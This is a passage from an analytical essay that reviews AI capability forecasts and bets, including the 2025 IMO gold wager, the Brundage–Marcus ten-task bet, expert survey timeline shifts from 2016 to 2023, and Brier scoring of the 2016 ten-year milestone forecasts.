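- If an AI wins gold, Yudkowsky gains log₂(0.16/0.08) = 1 bit.
- If none does, Christiano gains log₂(0.92/0.84) ≈ 0.13 bits.

Christiano soon added that observers might reasonably adjust much less, because neither man had thought about the question for long.

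Christiano first thought gold by 2025 was out of reach, but when he had to name a number, he looked up past problems and medal thresholds and raised his estimate. He later wrote that people tend to overestimate the difficulty of tasks in their own field, and that Yudkowsky had picked the forecast he most disagreed with.

Yudkowsky and Christiano had also forecast different events. Yudkowsky's was "the technical capability existing by end of 2025", while Christiano's was an AI built before an olympiad winning gold at it. About 2,900 people traded on Manifold's market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, which would resolve "yes" if either man acknowledged a success.

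One trader commenting on the market proposed testing OpenAI's o3-mini on the 2024 problems, arguing that a gold score would show the capability existed if the model had never seen them. Another replied that the result couldn't count because o3-mini didn't exist before the 2024 contest. A third pointed out that solutions go online almost immediately. New models would probably have trained on them by December 2025, and outsiders couldn't verify a company's assurance that it had filtered them out.

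Christiano answered that he would judge only by the 2025 olympiad. He later explained that "built before the IMO" meant the software and computing cluster had to exist and someone had to have chosen the settings. A company couldn't make a hundred full attempts and report the one that won. Under the other reading that divided the traders, which allowed attempts on the 2025 problems until December, he would have said about 10% instead of 8%.

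The outcome was the same under both readings. OpenAI announced on July 19, 2025 that an experimental model had solved five of that year's six IMO problems, and Google DeepMind announced the same result two days later. Both systems scored 35 of 42 points, exactly the threshold for gold. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reports that only Google had officially entered and that the IMO certified its result. Three former medalists graded OpenAI's answers. According to a comment on Christiano's post, the Manifold market then resolved "yes" and Christiano confirmed the outcome.

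*Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who warned against comparing such results with students' scores. He said a student who can't always reach bronze might reliably win gold with several days per problem, or with a team leader who submits only the best of six solutions. Tao declined to comment on any result whose method the company hadn't disclosed in advance. Christiano's rules, set before the contest, covered time limits and repeated attempts, but the evidence that OpenAI's model followed them comes largely from OpenAI.

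Other questions about the same event had different rules and different outcomes:

| Question | Requirement | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano and Yudkowsky's wager | An AI built before the contest wins gold | Yes |
| Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) | People outside the lab could already run the AI | No |
| Polymarket's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025* | Either of two named prize bodies shows that an AI has won | "No" last traded at 99.9 cents |

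On the second question, a trader cited a result that researchers had obtained after the contest with the publicly available Gemini 2.5 Pro. The market's creator rejected it because the researchers had given the model hints, and people who know the solutions can steer a model toward them, even unintentionally. The Polymarket contract attracted 929 traders and about $1 million in volume, yet an outsider would infer from its final price that AI had failed. One of its two sources, the IMO Grand Challenge, had called for the AI to be open source before the contest. Two people who made a $500 bet on olympiad gold had dropped that condition and named an adjudicator in advance, according to *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*.

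Christiano had also said that a gold medal, which would lose him the bet, might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%. But the medal was partly luck. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth, which neither system solved, was much harder. Christiano had separately given an AI a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem.

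### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

The bet between Miles Brundage and Gary Marcus comes closer to the idea that a capability can exist before anyone demonstrates it. They instruct the judges to decide whether each task is technically feasible with modest resources, such as $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work, so a task can count even if no company has tried it. Ten separate systems would not satisfy the terms, but some tailoring to each task is acceptable.

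They sort the tasks by difficulty:

- **Ordinary adults:** follow a new movie and explain its plot and characters, do the same for a new novel, write short biographies and obituaries of New York Times quality without invented facts, and learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
- **Experts:** write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases, and reliably produce more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code.
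- **The most capable people:** write Pulitzer-caliber books, write Oscar-caliber screenplays, make Nobel-caliber discoveries, and turn published proofs into a form that a computer can check.

Brundage needs eight tasks, so AI has to manage at least one of the three at prize level. Suppose the other seven were certain and the three prize-level tasks were independent. For Brundage to reach his break-even probability of 91%, each would need a chance *q* of about 55%:

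1 − (1 − q)³ = 0.91

The real requirement is higher because the three chances partly overlap. An AI that can't write a Pulitzer-caliber book probably can't write an Oscar-caliber screenplay either. Forecasts on Metaculus are consistent with this. In January 2025, forecasters gave a 99% chance that AI would read novels and answer questions about them reliably before 2030, and a 90% chance for the proofs. Metaculus forecasters gave Brundage only a 17% chance of winning, although his deadline is also two years earlier.

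After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about the proof task, the two men limited it to papers that build on existing libraries of computer-checked mathematics. The AI must convert all 20 test papers, which is still demanding. An AI that succeeded on 97% of such papers would pass only about 54% of the time (0.97^20).

The judges may take months, so a verdict could come well into 2028. A search in early December 2026 found no ruling on any of the ten tasks. According to *2025 in AI predictions*, Marcus predicted that no single system would solve more than four of them by the end of 2025.

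### Prices without an opponent

On December 30, 2025, the newsletter AI and Its Consequences published *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)* (Ren and Khoja, 2025), which gives 34 predictions with probabilities. Ren and Khoja write that they are "willing to place" each probability, but they name no stake or opponent. They ask readers who disagree to publish their own forecasts. Both work at the Center for AI Safety, and they describe their timelines as shorter than most forecasters'.

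These are the predictions closest to agents' work:

| Prediction | Deadline | Probability | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software tasks that take people at least eight hours, with 50% success | March 2027 | 90% | Met |
| A complete, professional-quality video game from one prompt | End of 2027 | 75% | Open |
| Persuasive legal briefs with no invented cases | End of 2027 | 85% | Open |
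| A drop-in remote worker | End of 2027 | 65% | Open |
| Rewriting a C project of over 500,000 lines in Rust | End of 2028 | 80% | Open |
| An AI running a business with at least ten employees | End of 2028 | 65% | Open |
| A one-person company worth $1 billion | End of 2029 | 70% | Open |
| A $100 billion company that AIs run entirely | End of 2035 | 75% | Open |

The first prediction came true within about two months, when METR estimated a 12-hour time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6. That estimate was imprecise, but METR's later results confirm that the prediction was correct.

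The video game has to include design, graphics, sound and code, and be playable from start to finish. The legal-brief prediction uses the same words as the task in the Brundage–Marcus bet, but doesn't specify how many briefs the AI must write or who will judge them. The number matters because writing one good brief is much easier than writing a thousand without inventing a case. The 65% for the remote worker is close to the last price found on Manifold, 61% in December 2024.

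The business must have more than $10 million in annual revenue and depend on long-term relations with other companies. It may employ people, but an AI must be in charge and make most of the day-to-day decisions, much as a chief executive does, so the question closely matches the running example of an AI-run business. A credible statement from the owner would be enough to resolve the question.

Two other predictions, by Ren and Khoja, are hard to reconcile, which an opponent in a wager would probably have noticed. They give a 70% chance that AI will be able to generate a "movie script" by early 2028, and the same chance that it will generate a full movie by the end of 2029. But the first prediction also requires something comparable to a big-budget studio film. If it means a film, the second probability should be higher because it allows more time. If it means only a script, 70% seems oddly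 cautious, since a script should be much easier to generate.

Ren and Khoja note that their 34 predictions are strongly correlated. If AI progress slows, many will fail together, so the results will provide less evidence than 34 independent predictions would.

### Cotra's predictions for 2026

Ajeya Cotra's January 2026 forecasts on Planned Obsolescence included two tasks in each of five areas. Cotra gave AI about an 80% chance of being able to do the easier task in each area by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance for the harder one, if it could spend roughly what a person would charge for the same work. In August, Cotra scored all ten forecasts in *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), with help from two AI models, Fable and Sol.

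| Area | Easier task (80%) | Verdict on August 13 | Harder task (20%) | Verdict on August 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game play | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Achieved | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not yet |
| Logistics | Organize a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organize a wedding for 100 guests | Clearly not |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a festival-quality film of over ten minutes | Not yet |
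| Game design | Make a simple two-hour visual novel | Probably achieved | Make an excellent ten-hour text adventure or an excellent visual novel | Clearly not |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest 2026 olympiad problem | Achieved | Write a paper for a top journal or conference | Ambiguous |

The olympiad result is the best established. Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, reported the first perfect score by an AI model, which required solving all six problems. ABC Color's *IA alcanza puntaje perfecto en Olimpiada Internacional de Matemáticas* (2026) reports that a Huawei system also earned full marks.

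Claude Fable finished Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours, which Cotra considered not far from a ten-year-old's time. Slay the Spire 2 was harder for agents, which won six of ten runs at the lowest difficulty and none of 21 at a higher one, even with software built specially for the game.

For the visual novel, the two models cited games on sale that their makers advertised as almost entirely AI-made. A visual novel is mostly text and pictures, with choices that change the story. Cotra suspected that people had intervened beyond the one-paragraph prompt allowed, but thought a good general-purpose agent could meet the strict terms. Nobody had run the exact test, so the verdict is about what AI could probably do.

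Nobody had documented an agent planning a whole children's birthday party, though every component seemed within reach. Fable guessed that it had already happened unnoticed, while Sol thought it hadn't, and Cotra leaned toward Sol's view. The necessary setup might take more effort and money than the party is worth.

Cotra's prediction about a mathematics paper was ambiguous because the task required agents both to find a result and to write it up. By August, agents had found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions, and proof-checking software had verified them. When Cotra declared the prediction beaten, people replied that agents couldn't explain the results well enough to write the paper alone. Cotra had mainly been thinking of the mathematics and considered the prediction beaten "in spirit". If the prediction had been a wager, an opponent might have made Cotra specify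 in January whether it required a theorem or a finished paper. AI's mathematical results have become stronger since, so the main doubt is whether agents can write the paper alone. A search found no later scorecard.

Cotra's impression was that AI was reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than predicted. The count alone doesn't show that. If each task had a constant daily chance of becoming feasible, an 80% chance for the year would imply a 62% chance by August 13:

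1 − 0.2^(211/351) = 0.62

The same calculation turns 20% into about 13%. Cotra should therefore have expected about three successes on the easier tasks and 0.6 on the harder ones by that date. The actual count was two clear successes and one probable success on the easier tasks, plus the ambiguous paper. Progress was ahead of schedule only if Cotra had expected most of the successes late in the year, which is a reasonable expectation when AI keeps improving.

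The January post also gave a 10% chance that AI research and development would be almost fully automated by the end of 2026. Cotra defined this as the point at which the leading company could dismiss all its technical staff and lose less than a quarter of its pace. Other forecasters thought 10% was too high, but Cotra wrote on Planned Obsolescence that the figure seemed right again after Opus 4.6. In August, Cotra did not think the ten smaller tasks were automatically a reason to raise it, because they had been chosen partly for being easy to specify, and such tasks also tend to be easier for AI.

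## How estimates moved between 2016 and 2026

When Cotra revises a forecast, the same person has changed their mind about the same question. Surveys from different years are harder to compare, and the comparison works only if the question stayed the same. In *AI Impacts Survey*, a review of the 2023 results, thezvi considers the 2116 date for full automation of labor (FAOL) meaningless except for comparison with earlier and later answers to similarly worded questions.

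AI Impacts defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, mistakenly describes AI Impacts' HLMI as AI that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". That definition comes from an older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom and is much easier to meet. A trend line through both surveys would partly reflect the change of definition.

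### Dates and distances

A forecast can be a calendar date or a number of years from the survey. If people give the same date in 2016 and 2022, the number of years falls by six, but if they answer "20 years" both times, the date moves six years later. The table gives the combined forecasts from Grace and colleagues as dates, with the number of years from each survey in brackets.

| Milestone and probability | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
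|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 50% | 2061 (45 years) | 2060 (38 years) | 2047 (24 years) |
| HLMI, 10% | 2025 (9 years) | 2029 (7 years) | 2027 (4 years) |
| FAOL, 50% | 2138 (122 years) | 2164 (142 years) | 2116 (93 years) |
| FAOL, 10% | 2036 (20 years) | 2050 (28 years) | 2037 (14 years) |

Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved only one year earlier, from 2061 to 2060. HLMI was seven years closer in 2022, but six of those years were the time between the surveys. The one-year shift may mean nothing, because the organizers first reported the 2022 date as 2059, and small changes to their code and data cleaning moved it to 2060.

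The 50% date for HLMI barely moved, from 2061 in the 2016 forecast to 2060 in the 2022 survey, but the 2022 respondents expected slightly faster progress than the 2016 forecast implied. The 2016 forecast put the chance of HLMI by 2025 at 10%, so suppose it put the chance by 2022 at 7%. HLMI had not arrived by 2022, so someone who had learned nothing else would drop that 7% and rescale the rest of the curve. Their new 50% date would be where the old curve reached 53.5% (7% plus half of the remaining 93%), a few years after 2061.

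Between the 2016 and 2023 surveys, the 50% date for HLMI moved 14 years earlier, but the 10% date moved two years later. The passage of time also helps explain the later 10% date, because respondents were unlikely to keep giving HLMI a 10% chance by 2025 as that year approached without it.

The estimated date for FAOL moved 26 years later and then 48 years earlier, ending 22 years earlier than in 2016. The 2016 date came from 97 responses and the 2022 date, 2164, came from 202, so 2164 may have been unusually late by chance. If so, part of the 48-year drop was a return to a more typical answer.

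### Smaller changes for concrete tasks

The 2022 and 2023 surveys were 14 months apart and had 32 tasks in common. The combined dates for these tasks moved an average of 1.0 year earlier. Twenty-one moved earlier and 11 later.

Grace and colleagues also tested whether the shifts were larger than chance would produce, using answers from the fixed-probabilities format and leaving out the most extreme ones before averaging. The table includes all seven tasks with shifts that were statistically significant at the usual 5% level, two tasks with shifts that weren't, and the four occupations. A positive number means people expected the milestone sooner.

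| Milestone | Average shift in years | Uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|
| Write a best-selling novel or story | 6.1 | 2.4 to 9.7 |
| Answer factual questions that have no settled answer | 5.0 | 1.1 to 8.9 |
| Beat the fastest runners over 5 km with a two-legged robot | 3.5 | 0.3 to 6.8 |
| Transcribe accented speech in a noisy place | 2.7 | 1.1 to 4.4 |
| Translate a new language after watching subtitled films | 2.7 | 0.8 to 4.6 |
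| Answer open-ended questions by searching the web | 2.3 | 0.2 to 4.3 |
| Make a video of a scene from a new angle | 1.9 | 0.2 to 3.7 |
| Phone banking | 1.2 | −0.7 to 3.1 |
| Prove publishable theorems | −0.1 | −7.4 to 7.2 |
| Occupation: AI researcher | 21.8 | 8.6 to 35.1 |
| Occupation: surgeon | 5.9 | 0.3 to 11.6 |
| Occupation: retail salesperson | 3.5 | 1.0 to 5.9 |
| Occupation: truck driver | −0.1 | −2.7 to 2.4 |

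If nothing had changed, one or two of the 32 tasks would probably have passed the threshold by chance. The chance of seven or more passing would be less than one in a thousand, assuming independent tests, so researchers almost certainly changed their minds about some tasks. It is harder to say which ones, because no single task met a strict correction for running 32 tests. That correction requires a p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if nothing had changed) below 0.0016, and the lowest, for the best-seller, was 0.0038.

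Grace and colleagues don't specify whether these shifts are in calendar dates or in years from the survey, which is how respondents answered. The shift is positive for 27 of the 32 tasks, but the combined date moved earlier for only 21. Subtracting 14 months from every shift leaves 22 positive, which suggests that the tests compared years from the survey. If so, only the best-seller task clearly has an earlier date. Three tasks have later dates: deducing the physical laws of a virtual world, beating the best StarCraft 2 players and, by a narrow margin, playing new Angry Birds levels. The shift for AI researchers remains clearly positive after the subtraction.

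AI Impacts used both measures in its summary of the results. It reported a change of date for AI researchers, whose work was forecast to be automatable a quarter of a century earlier than in the previous survey. It also reported that the forecast for best-selling fiction had "dropped by more than half to ~2030", which makes sense only as a change in distance from the survey date.

The seven projects that an AI must finish alone were new to the survey in 2023, so there are no earlier estimates to show whether researchers expected AI to build the payment website sooner after ChatGPT appeared.

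One of the seven milestones has a later date to compare. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) cites the survey's December 2024 edition, in which more than 1,000 researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for solving a long-standing mathematics problem. The 2023 date was 2050. The difference may come from the method, because Todd describes the new figure as a median and the old one comes from an averaged curve. There is no sign that researchers had come to expect this milestone sooner. A search found no HLMI or FAOL dates from the 2024 edition.

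### Why the broad questions moved further

Forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) moved by similar proportions between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, although the HLMI date moved by 13 years and the FAOL date by 48. Measured from 2023, the 2022 respondents put HLMI 37 years away and FAOL 141 years away. The 2023 respondents put them 24 and 93 years away, so both distances shrank by about a third.

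The small shifts for the 32 tasks are roughly what would happen if researchers had simply concluded that AI was progressing 1.5 times as fast as they had thought. A task six years away would then move two years closer, and tasks expected within two or three years would move even less.

The shape of the curves has a similar effect. In Adamczewski's rerun, the FAOL curve takes 59 years to rise from 20% to 50%, or about half a percentage point a year. Adding ten points to everyone's probability would therefore make the 50% date about 20 years earlier. On a curve that rises five points a year, the same change would make it only two years earlier.

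But researchers did not move all their forecasts forward equally. In 2023, they expected truck driving to be automated in about 12 years. If that wait had also shrunk by a third, the expected date would have moved about six years earlier, but it barely moved. In the same block of questions, the expected date for automating the AI researcher's job moved about 22 years earlier. Between the two surveys, language models became much better at writing code and explaining papers but remained unable to drive trucks.

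This may also help explain why estimates for the broad questions moved. Those dates depend on the hardest work a respondent can think of, and when researchers named an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, computer and mathematical work was the most common category. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had just made that work look easier to automate. Writing a best-selling novel and answering open-ended questions are also close to what language models do, and estimates for both moved noticeably. The street race is an exception. The estimate for the theorem task should have moved too, but its range is too wide to show whether it did.

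Researchers came to expect HLMI sooner, but some of their forecasts about what would follow it did not change. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress would become explosive within two years of HLMI, and an 80% chance within 30 years.

### LEAP's first and eighth waves

In mid-2025 and again in April and May 2026, LEAP asked its panel how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040. Panelists answered on the Technological Richter Scale, which the forecaster Nate Silver devised to rank technologies from 1 to 10. Credit cards are at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at 8 ("century"), agriculture at 9 ("millennium") and the rise of humans at 10 ("epoch").

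Panelists assigned probabilities to the levels, and the Forecasting Research Institute used them to calculate each person's expected level. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose by 0.20, from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' rose by 0.39, from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average rose by only 0.07, to 7.25.

About 74% of panelists stayed within one point of their earlier answer, while 15% raised it by more than a point and 11% lowered it by more than a point. But the share of experts who considered "technology of the century" the most likely level rose from 38% to 53%, and that level replaced "technology of the decade" as the superforecasters' most common choice.

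These figures measure impact rather than dates. A panelist could raise their answer because they expect capable agents sooner, or because they expect the same agents to change society more. Averaging the answers also gives equal weight to the step from credit cards to electricity and the step from electricity to agriculture. Nobody can convert an increase of 0.20 into a number of years, and the first wave has no date for AGI to compare with the eighth wave's.

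### Metaculus and its changing crowd

Metaculus has long-running questions about general AI, but a search found no dated record of how their forecasts have changed, so they can't be included in the comparison.

Such a record would also mix changes of opinion with changes in who was forecasting, because newcomers' forecasts carry much more weight than old ones. This may partly explain why the predicted date for an AI chief executive moved so far between the two copies of that question.

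### Revisions by named forecasters

The best-known individual revisions come from the AI Futures Project. In April 2025, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described a scenario in which AI becomes superhuman within a few years. Many readers took 2027 as its forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI). In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note explaining that 2027 had been their modal (single most likely) year and that their median dates were somewhat later.

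A forecaster's mode and median can differ by years. Suppose someone gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 5% in each year after that. Their mode is 2027, but their median is 2030, because the cumulative probability doesn't reach 50% until the end of that year. A reader who compared the mode with a median from a later article would think the forecaster's timeline had lengthened by three years, even if the forecast hadn't changed.

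The project's later updates use milestones with narrower definitions. For a **superhuman AI researcher**, the test is whether a company would prefer automated researchers alone to a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. On August 16, 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, the member of the group who expected the fastest progress, gave this milestone a 50% chance of being reached before 2029. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in the accompanying post, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, that their timelines had become slightly shorter. Their original model relied on METR's time horizons, but they now also considered revenue and the speedup that AI gives programmers.

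Less than three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Kokotajlo's forecast for the same milestone had shifted by at least a year. The words "after all" in the post's full title suggest that the group had come to favor later years in the meantime, and that its forecasts had therefore moved in both directions.

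The main new evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical pace and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, close to 2^0.8. Under their most aggressive forecast in August, a speedup that large by November had less than a 4% chance.

METR would not have been surprised by an overall speedup from 1.3 to 3 times. The same calculation converts that range to a speedup due to AI of about 1.2 to 2.4 times. A result near the bottom of the range would give them much less reason to revise their dates. They also tried several simpler extrapolations. Most gave 2027, but one based on staff's own estimates of how much AI raises their productivity gave mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their full model that matched the 1.7 figure, the median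 was February 2027. The median was later when they also required a speedup of 1.2 times in May 2026, because the model then implied slower growth.

Todd revised forecasts because of both new results and a better reading of existing trends. In early 2025, it wasn't clear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and Todd often chose forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd had also thought of benchmark gains in percentage points, but scores had been following a curve on which a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. Todd had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025.

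### Separating the possible causes

New evidence best explains why the forecasts changed between 2022 and 2023. Dates moved most for work that resembles what the new language models could do. The HLMI forecast also moved too far for question format to explain. Even in the fixed-years format, which produces later dates, the 2023 respondents put HLMI 34 years away, compared with 37 years in the combined 2022 forecast.

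**A changed sample** probably contributed little to the shift in 2023, since adding four venues hardly changed the answers. Comparing venues can't rule out a change within the two original conferences, where different people publish each year. The shift between 2016 and 2022 spans six years of such turnover and is based on far fewer respondents.

**Changed wording** is an even less likely cause. The HLMI and FAOL questions stayed the same, and the organizers made only minor edits to some task descriptions between 2016 and 2022.

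**Herding**, in which people move toward a view because others hold it, is harder to rule out. The 2023 invitations linked to earlier editions, so respondents could look up the previous dates before answering. Copying those dates would have made the forecasts more stable. If respondents in 2022 knew the 2016 result, copying might help explain why the HLMI forecast hardly moved between those years. Respondents could also have followed the change in public mood after ChatGPT, but that should have shifted the forecasts for truck drivers as well as those for AI researchers. The organizers could test for copying by including the link in only half of the invitations.

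The risk is greater among named forecasters, who read one another's work and often react to the same evidence. Nine days after the AI Futures Project's November update, *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reported that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the following year. If several forecasters shorten their timelines in the same month and most of them are relying on METR's estimate for Anthropic, an error in that estimate would affect most of their forecasts, even though the changes may look like independent confirmation.

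## Scoring the long-range milestone forecasts

Some of the forecasts that researchers made in 2016 have now reached their dates and can be checked against what AI has done. Patrick Levermore made a first comparison in early 2023, more than three years before the ten-year forecasts came due in 2026.

### The first six and a half years

Levermore used the median fixed-probabilities answers for all 32 tasks. Because a task counts as feasible if a leading lab could do it in under a year, Levermore used the forecasts for 5.5 years after the survey and allowed labs one more year to do the work. The forecasts implied that AI would achieve about 9 of the tasks by February 2023. Levermore judged that it had achieved 10, with a 90% chance that the right number was between 7 and 15.

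The Brier score was 0.21, somewhat better than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. Levermore rounded each probability down to the nearest of the three levels, and used 10% for tasks that hadn't yet reached their 10% year. Four of the tasks show how this works:

| Task | Years to a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | Forecast used | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write simple Python code | 3, 10, 20 | 10% | Achieved | 0.81 |
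| Win the World Series of Poker | 1, 3, 5.5 | 90% | Achieved | 0.01 |
| Beat people at new Angry Birds levels | 2, 4, 6 | 50% | Not achieved | 0.25 |
| Assemble any LEGO set | 5, 10, 15 | 10% | Not achieved | 0.01 |

The rounding is harsh on the Python forecast, because 5.5 years is well past the 10% year. A straight line between the 10% and 50% points gives

10% + 40% × (5.5 − 3)/(10 − 3) ≈ 24%

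and reduces the squared gap from 0.81 to about 0.57. Levermore thought that rounding treated the experts unfairly for this reason. But the same correction raises the Angry Birds forecast from 50% to 80%, and its squared gap from 0.25 to 0.64. Interpolating all 32 forecasts gives a score of 0.22, so the rounding hardly mattered overall.

Levermore also tested whether later or earlier dates would have scored better. Multiplying every waiting time by 1.5 worsened the score to about 0.27, and dividing by 1.5 worsened it to 0.29. The researchers had therefore judged the overall pace well.

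The researchers were less successful at predicting which tasks would come first. Someone who expected nine successes and gave every task the same 28% chance would have scored 0.22, about as well as they did. Levermore shuffled the forecasts among the tasks and got 0.31, which suggested that the researchers knew something about the order. However, that was a single random shuffle, and the average over all possible shuffles is 0.27.

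### Disputed verdicts

The score also depends on who decides what AI has achieved. After readers objected, Levermore changed the verdict on StarCraft to "not achieved" and the one on explaining game moves to "achieved", which raised the score from 0.19 to 0.21. The verdict on sorting was based on a very fast sorting program. A researcher at AI Impacts initially disagreed with that verdict because the survey had asked for a system that learns to sort without being given the form of the solution.

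The high school history essay was another close call. Levermore found no AI-written essay that had clearly earned high marks by February 2023, but accepted soon afterward that Microsoft's Bing chatbot could probably write one. Counting the essay as achieved would have raised the score to 0.24. When a task with a 10% forecast changes from "not achieved" to "achieved", its squared gap rises from 0.01 to 0.81, which raises the average over 32 tasks by 0.025.

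Many of these disputes arise because a milestone can be feasible before anyone has achieved it. This distinction matters most for games. If labs lose interest in Angry Birds, nobody will demonstrate a winning system, even if a small team could build one in a few months.

One reader of Levermore's post suspected that the good result was luck. Respondents to the 2022 survey had put several tasks about five years away, including some that ChatGPT could do within months and at least one that AI had already done.

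### The ten-year forecasts from 2016

AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) lists the median fixed-years answers, including the chance that each task would be feasible within ten years. By Levermore's dating, those ten years ended around August 2026. The definition of "feasible" allows another year, until August 2027, so results from autumn 2026 count.

In the table, "yes" means that AI has done the task or that a leading lab could almost certainly do it within a year. "Probably" marks a verdict that a reasonable judge might reverse. Only the mathematics verdicts are based on documented results from 2026. The rest are informal judgments of what current systems can do, made without testing them on the tasks exactly as worded. Of the 32 verdicts, 20 are doubtful.

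| Task | Chance given in 2016 | Verdict in December 2026 | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat people at new Angry Birds levels | 90% | Probably no | 0.81 |
| Beat the best StarCraft 2 players from video of the screen | 70% | Probably no | 0.49 |
| Win the World Series of Poker | 70% | Yes | 0.09 |
| Transcribe accented speech in a noisy place | 65% | Yes | 0.12 |
| Imitate a new Taylor Swift song | 60% | Probably yes | 0.16 |
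| Assemble any LEGO set | 57.5% | Probably no | 0.33 |
| Fold laundry like a store employee | 55% | Probably no | 0.30 |
| Translate as well as an untrained bilingual | 50% | Yes | 0.25 |
| Sort images into unfamiliar classes | 50% | Yes | 0.25 |
| Make a video of a scene from a new angle | 50% | Yes | 0.25 |
| Read aloud like a voice actor | 50% | Probably yes | 0.25 |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 50% | Probably yes | 0.25 |
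| Learn to sort long lists | 50% | Probably yes | 0.25 |
| Write simple Python code | 50% | Yes | 0.25 |
| Answer factoid questions | 50% | Yes | 0.25 |
| Answer open-ended questions by searching the web | 50% | Yes | 0.25 |
| Phone banking | 40% | Probably yes | 0.36 |
| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes | 40% | Probably no | 0.16 |
| Answer questions that have no settled answer | 40% | Yes | 0.36 |
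| Translate a new language after watching subtitled films | 30% | Probably yes | 0.49 |
| Beat the fastest runners over 5 km | 30% | Probably yes | 0.49 |
| Explain a machine's game moves | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
| Write a US Top 40 song | 27.5% | Probably yes | 0.53 |
| Recognize an object after seeing one image | 25% | Probably yes | 0.56 |
| Play a random new game like a novice within 10 minutes | 25% | Probably no | 0.06 |
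| Write a high-grade history essay | 25% | Yes | 0.56 |
| Translate a new language from one bilingual document | 20% | Probably yes | 0.64 |
| Deduce the physical laws of a virtual world | 20% | Probably yes | 0.64 |
| Beat the best Go players after equal practice | 10% | Probably no | 0.01 |
| Prove and generate publishable theorems | 5% | Probably yes | 0.90 |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics contest | 5% | Yes | 0.90 |
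| Write best-selling fiction | 1% | Probably no | 0.00 |

The 12 firm verdicts cover nine of Levermore's ten tasks, plus translation, the history essay and the Putnam contest. Levermore's remaining task is the disputed sorting task. For several doubtful tasks, AI clearly has the ability, but the standard is vague. A song "good enough" for the Top 40 need not reach the chart, and a phone service might solve customers' problems but annoy them more than a person would. The street race is a tentative yes because the fastest humanoid robots appear to have reached elite human pace in road races.

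Several of the milestones tentatively scored as unmet, such as the Go task and the 20-minute Atari task, limit how much an AI may practice. Labs can usually let a system practice far more than a person could, so they have little commercial reason to work under such limits. The researchers' most confident forecast, 90% for Angry Birds, is among the hardest to confirm.

By these verdicts, AI has achieved 24 of the tasks, while the forecast probabilities add up to only 12.9. The Brier score is 0.37, worse than always answering 50%. That score depends heavily on the doubtful cases, as the next table shows. The table's last column uses the fixed-probabilities answers, interpolated to ten years and capped at 90%. Those answers imply 18.4 successes.

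| Treatment of doubtful tasks | Tasks achieved | Fixed-years score | Fixed-probabilities score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts as in the table | 24 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| Every "probably yes" becomes "no" | 12 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Every "probably no" becomes "yes" | 32 | 0.40 | 0.24 |

The fixed-years respondents expected 12.9 successes, and under the strictest reading there were 12. Under either of the other two readings, they were far too cautious. Their score could range from 0.19, if every doubtful verdict favored their forecasts, to 0.45, if every one went against them.

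Some verdicts affect the scores much more than others. Reversing the verdict on best-selling fiction would raise the fixed-years score by 0.03, because respondents gave that milestone only a 1% chance. Reversing the verdict on voice acting would change nothing, because a 50% forecast gets the same penalty whether or not the milestone was met.

The ten-year results also do not show which question format is more accurate. The fixed-years answers score better if a task counts as feasible only when the evidence is firm, but the fixed-probabilities answers score better if tasks that labs could probably do but haven't shown also count.

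The forecasts ranked the tasks poorly under the main verdicts. Respondents gave an average chance of 39% to the 24 tasks that AI has achieved and 44% to the eight it hasn't. They overestimated AI's chances in games and robotics relative to language and mathematics. In 2023, Levermore had already noticed that progress was faster than expected in text and coding and slower in games and robotics.

### The seven unassisted projects from 2023

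The 50% dates for the seven projects that Grace and colleagues added in 2023 are all still in the future. An unfinished project therefore hasn't missed its date, though an early success can show that a forecast was too late. The table separates the ability to do the work from the condition that the AI gets no further human input after it starts.

| Project | 50% date | Can AI do the work? | Without further human input? |
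|---|---|---|---|
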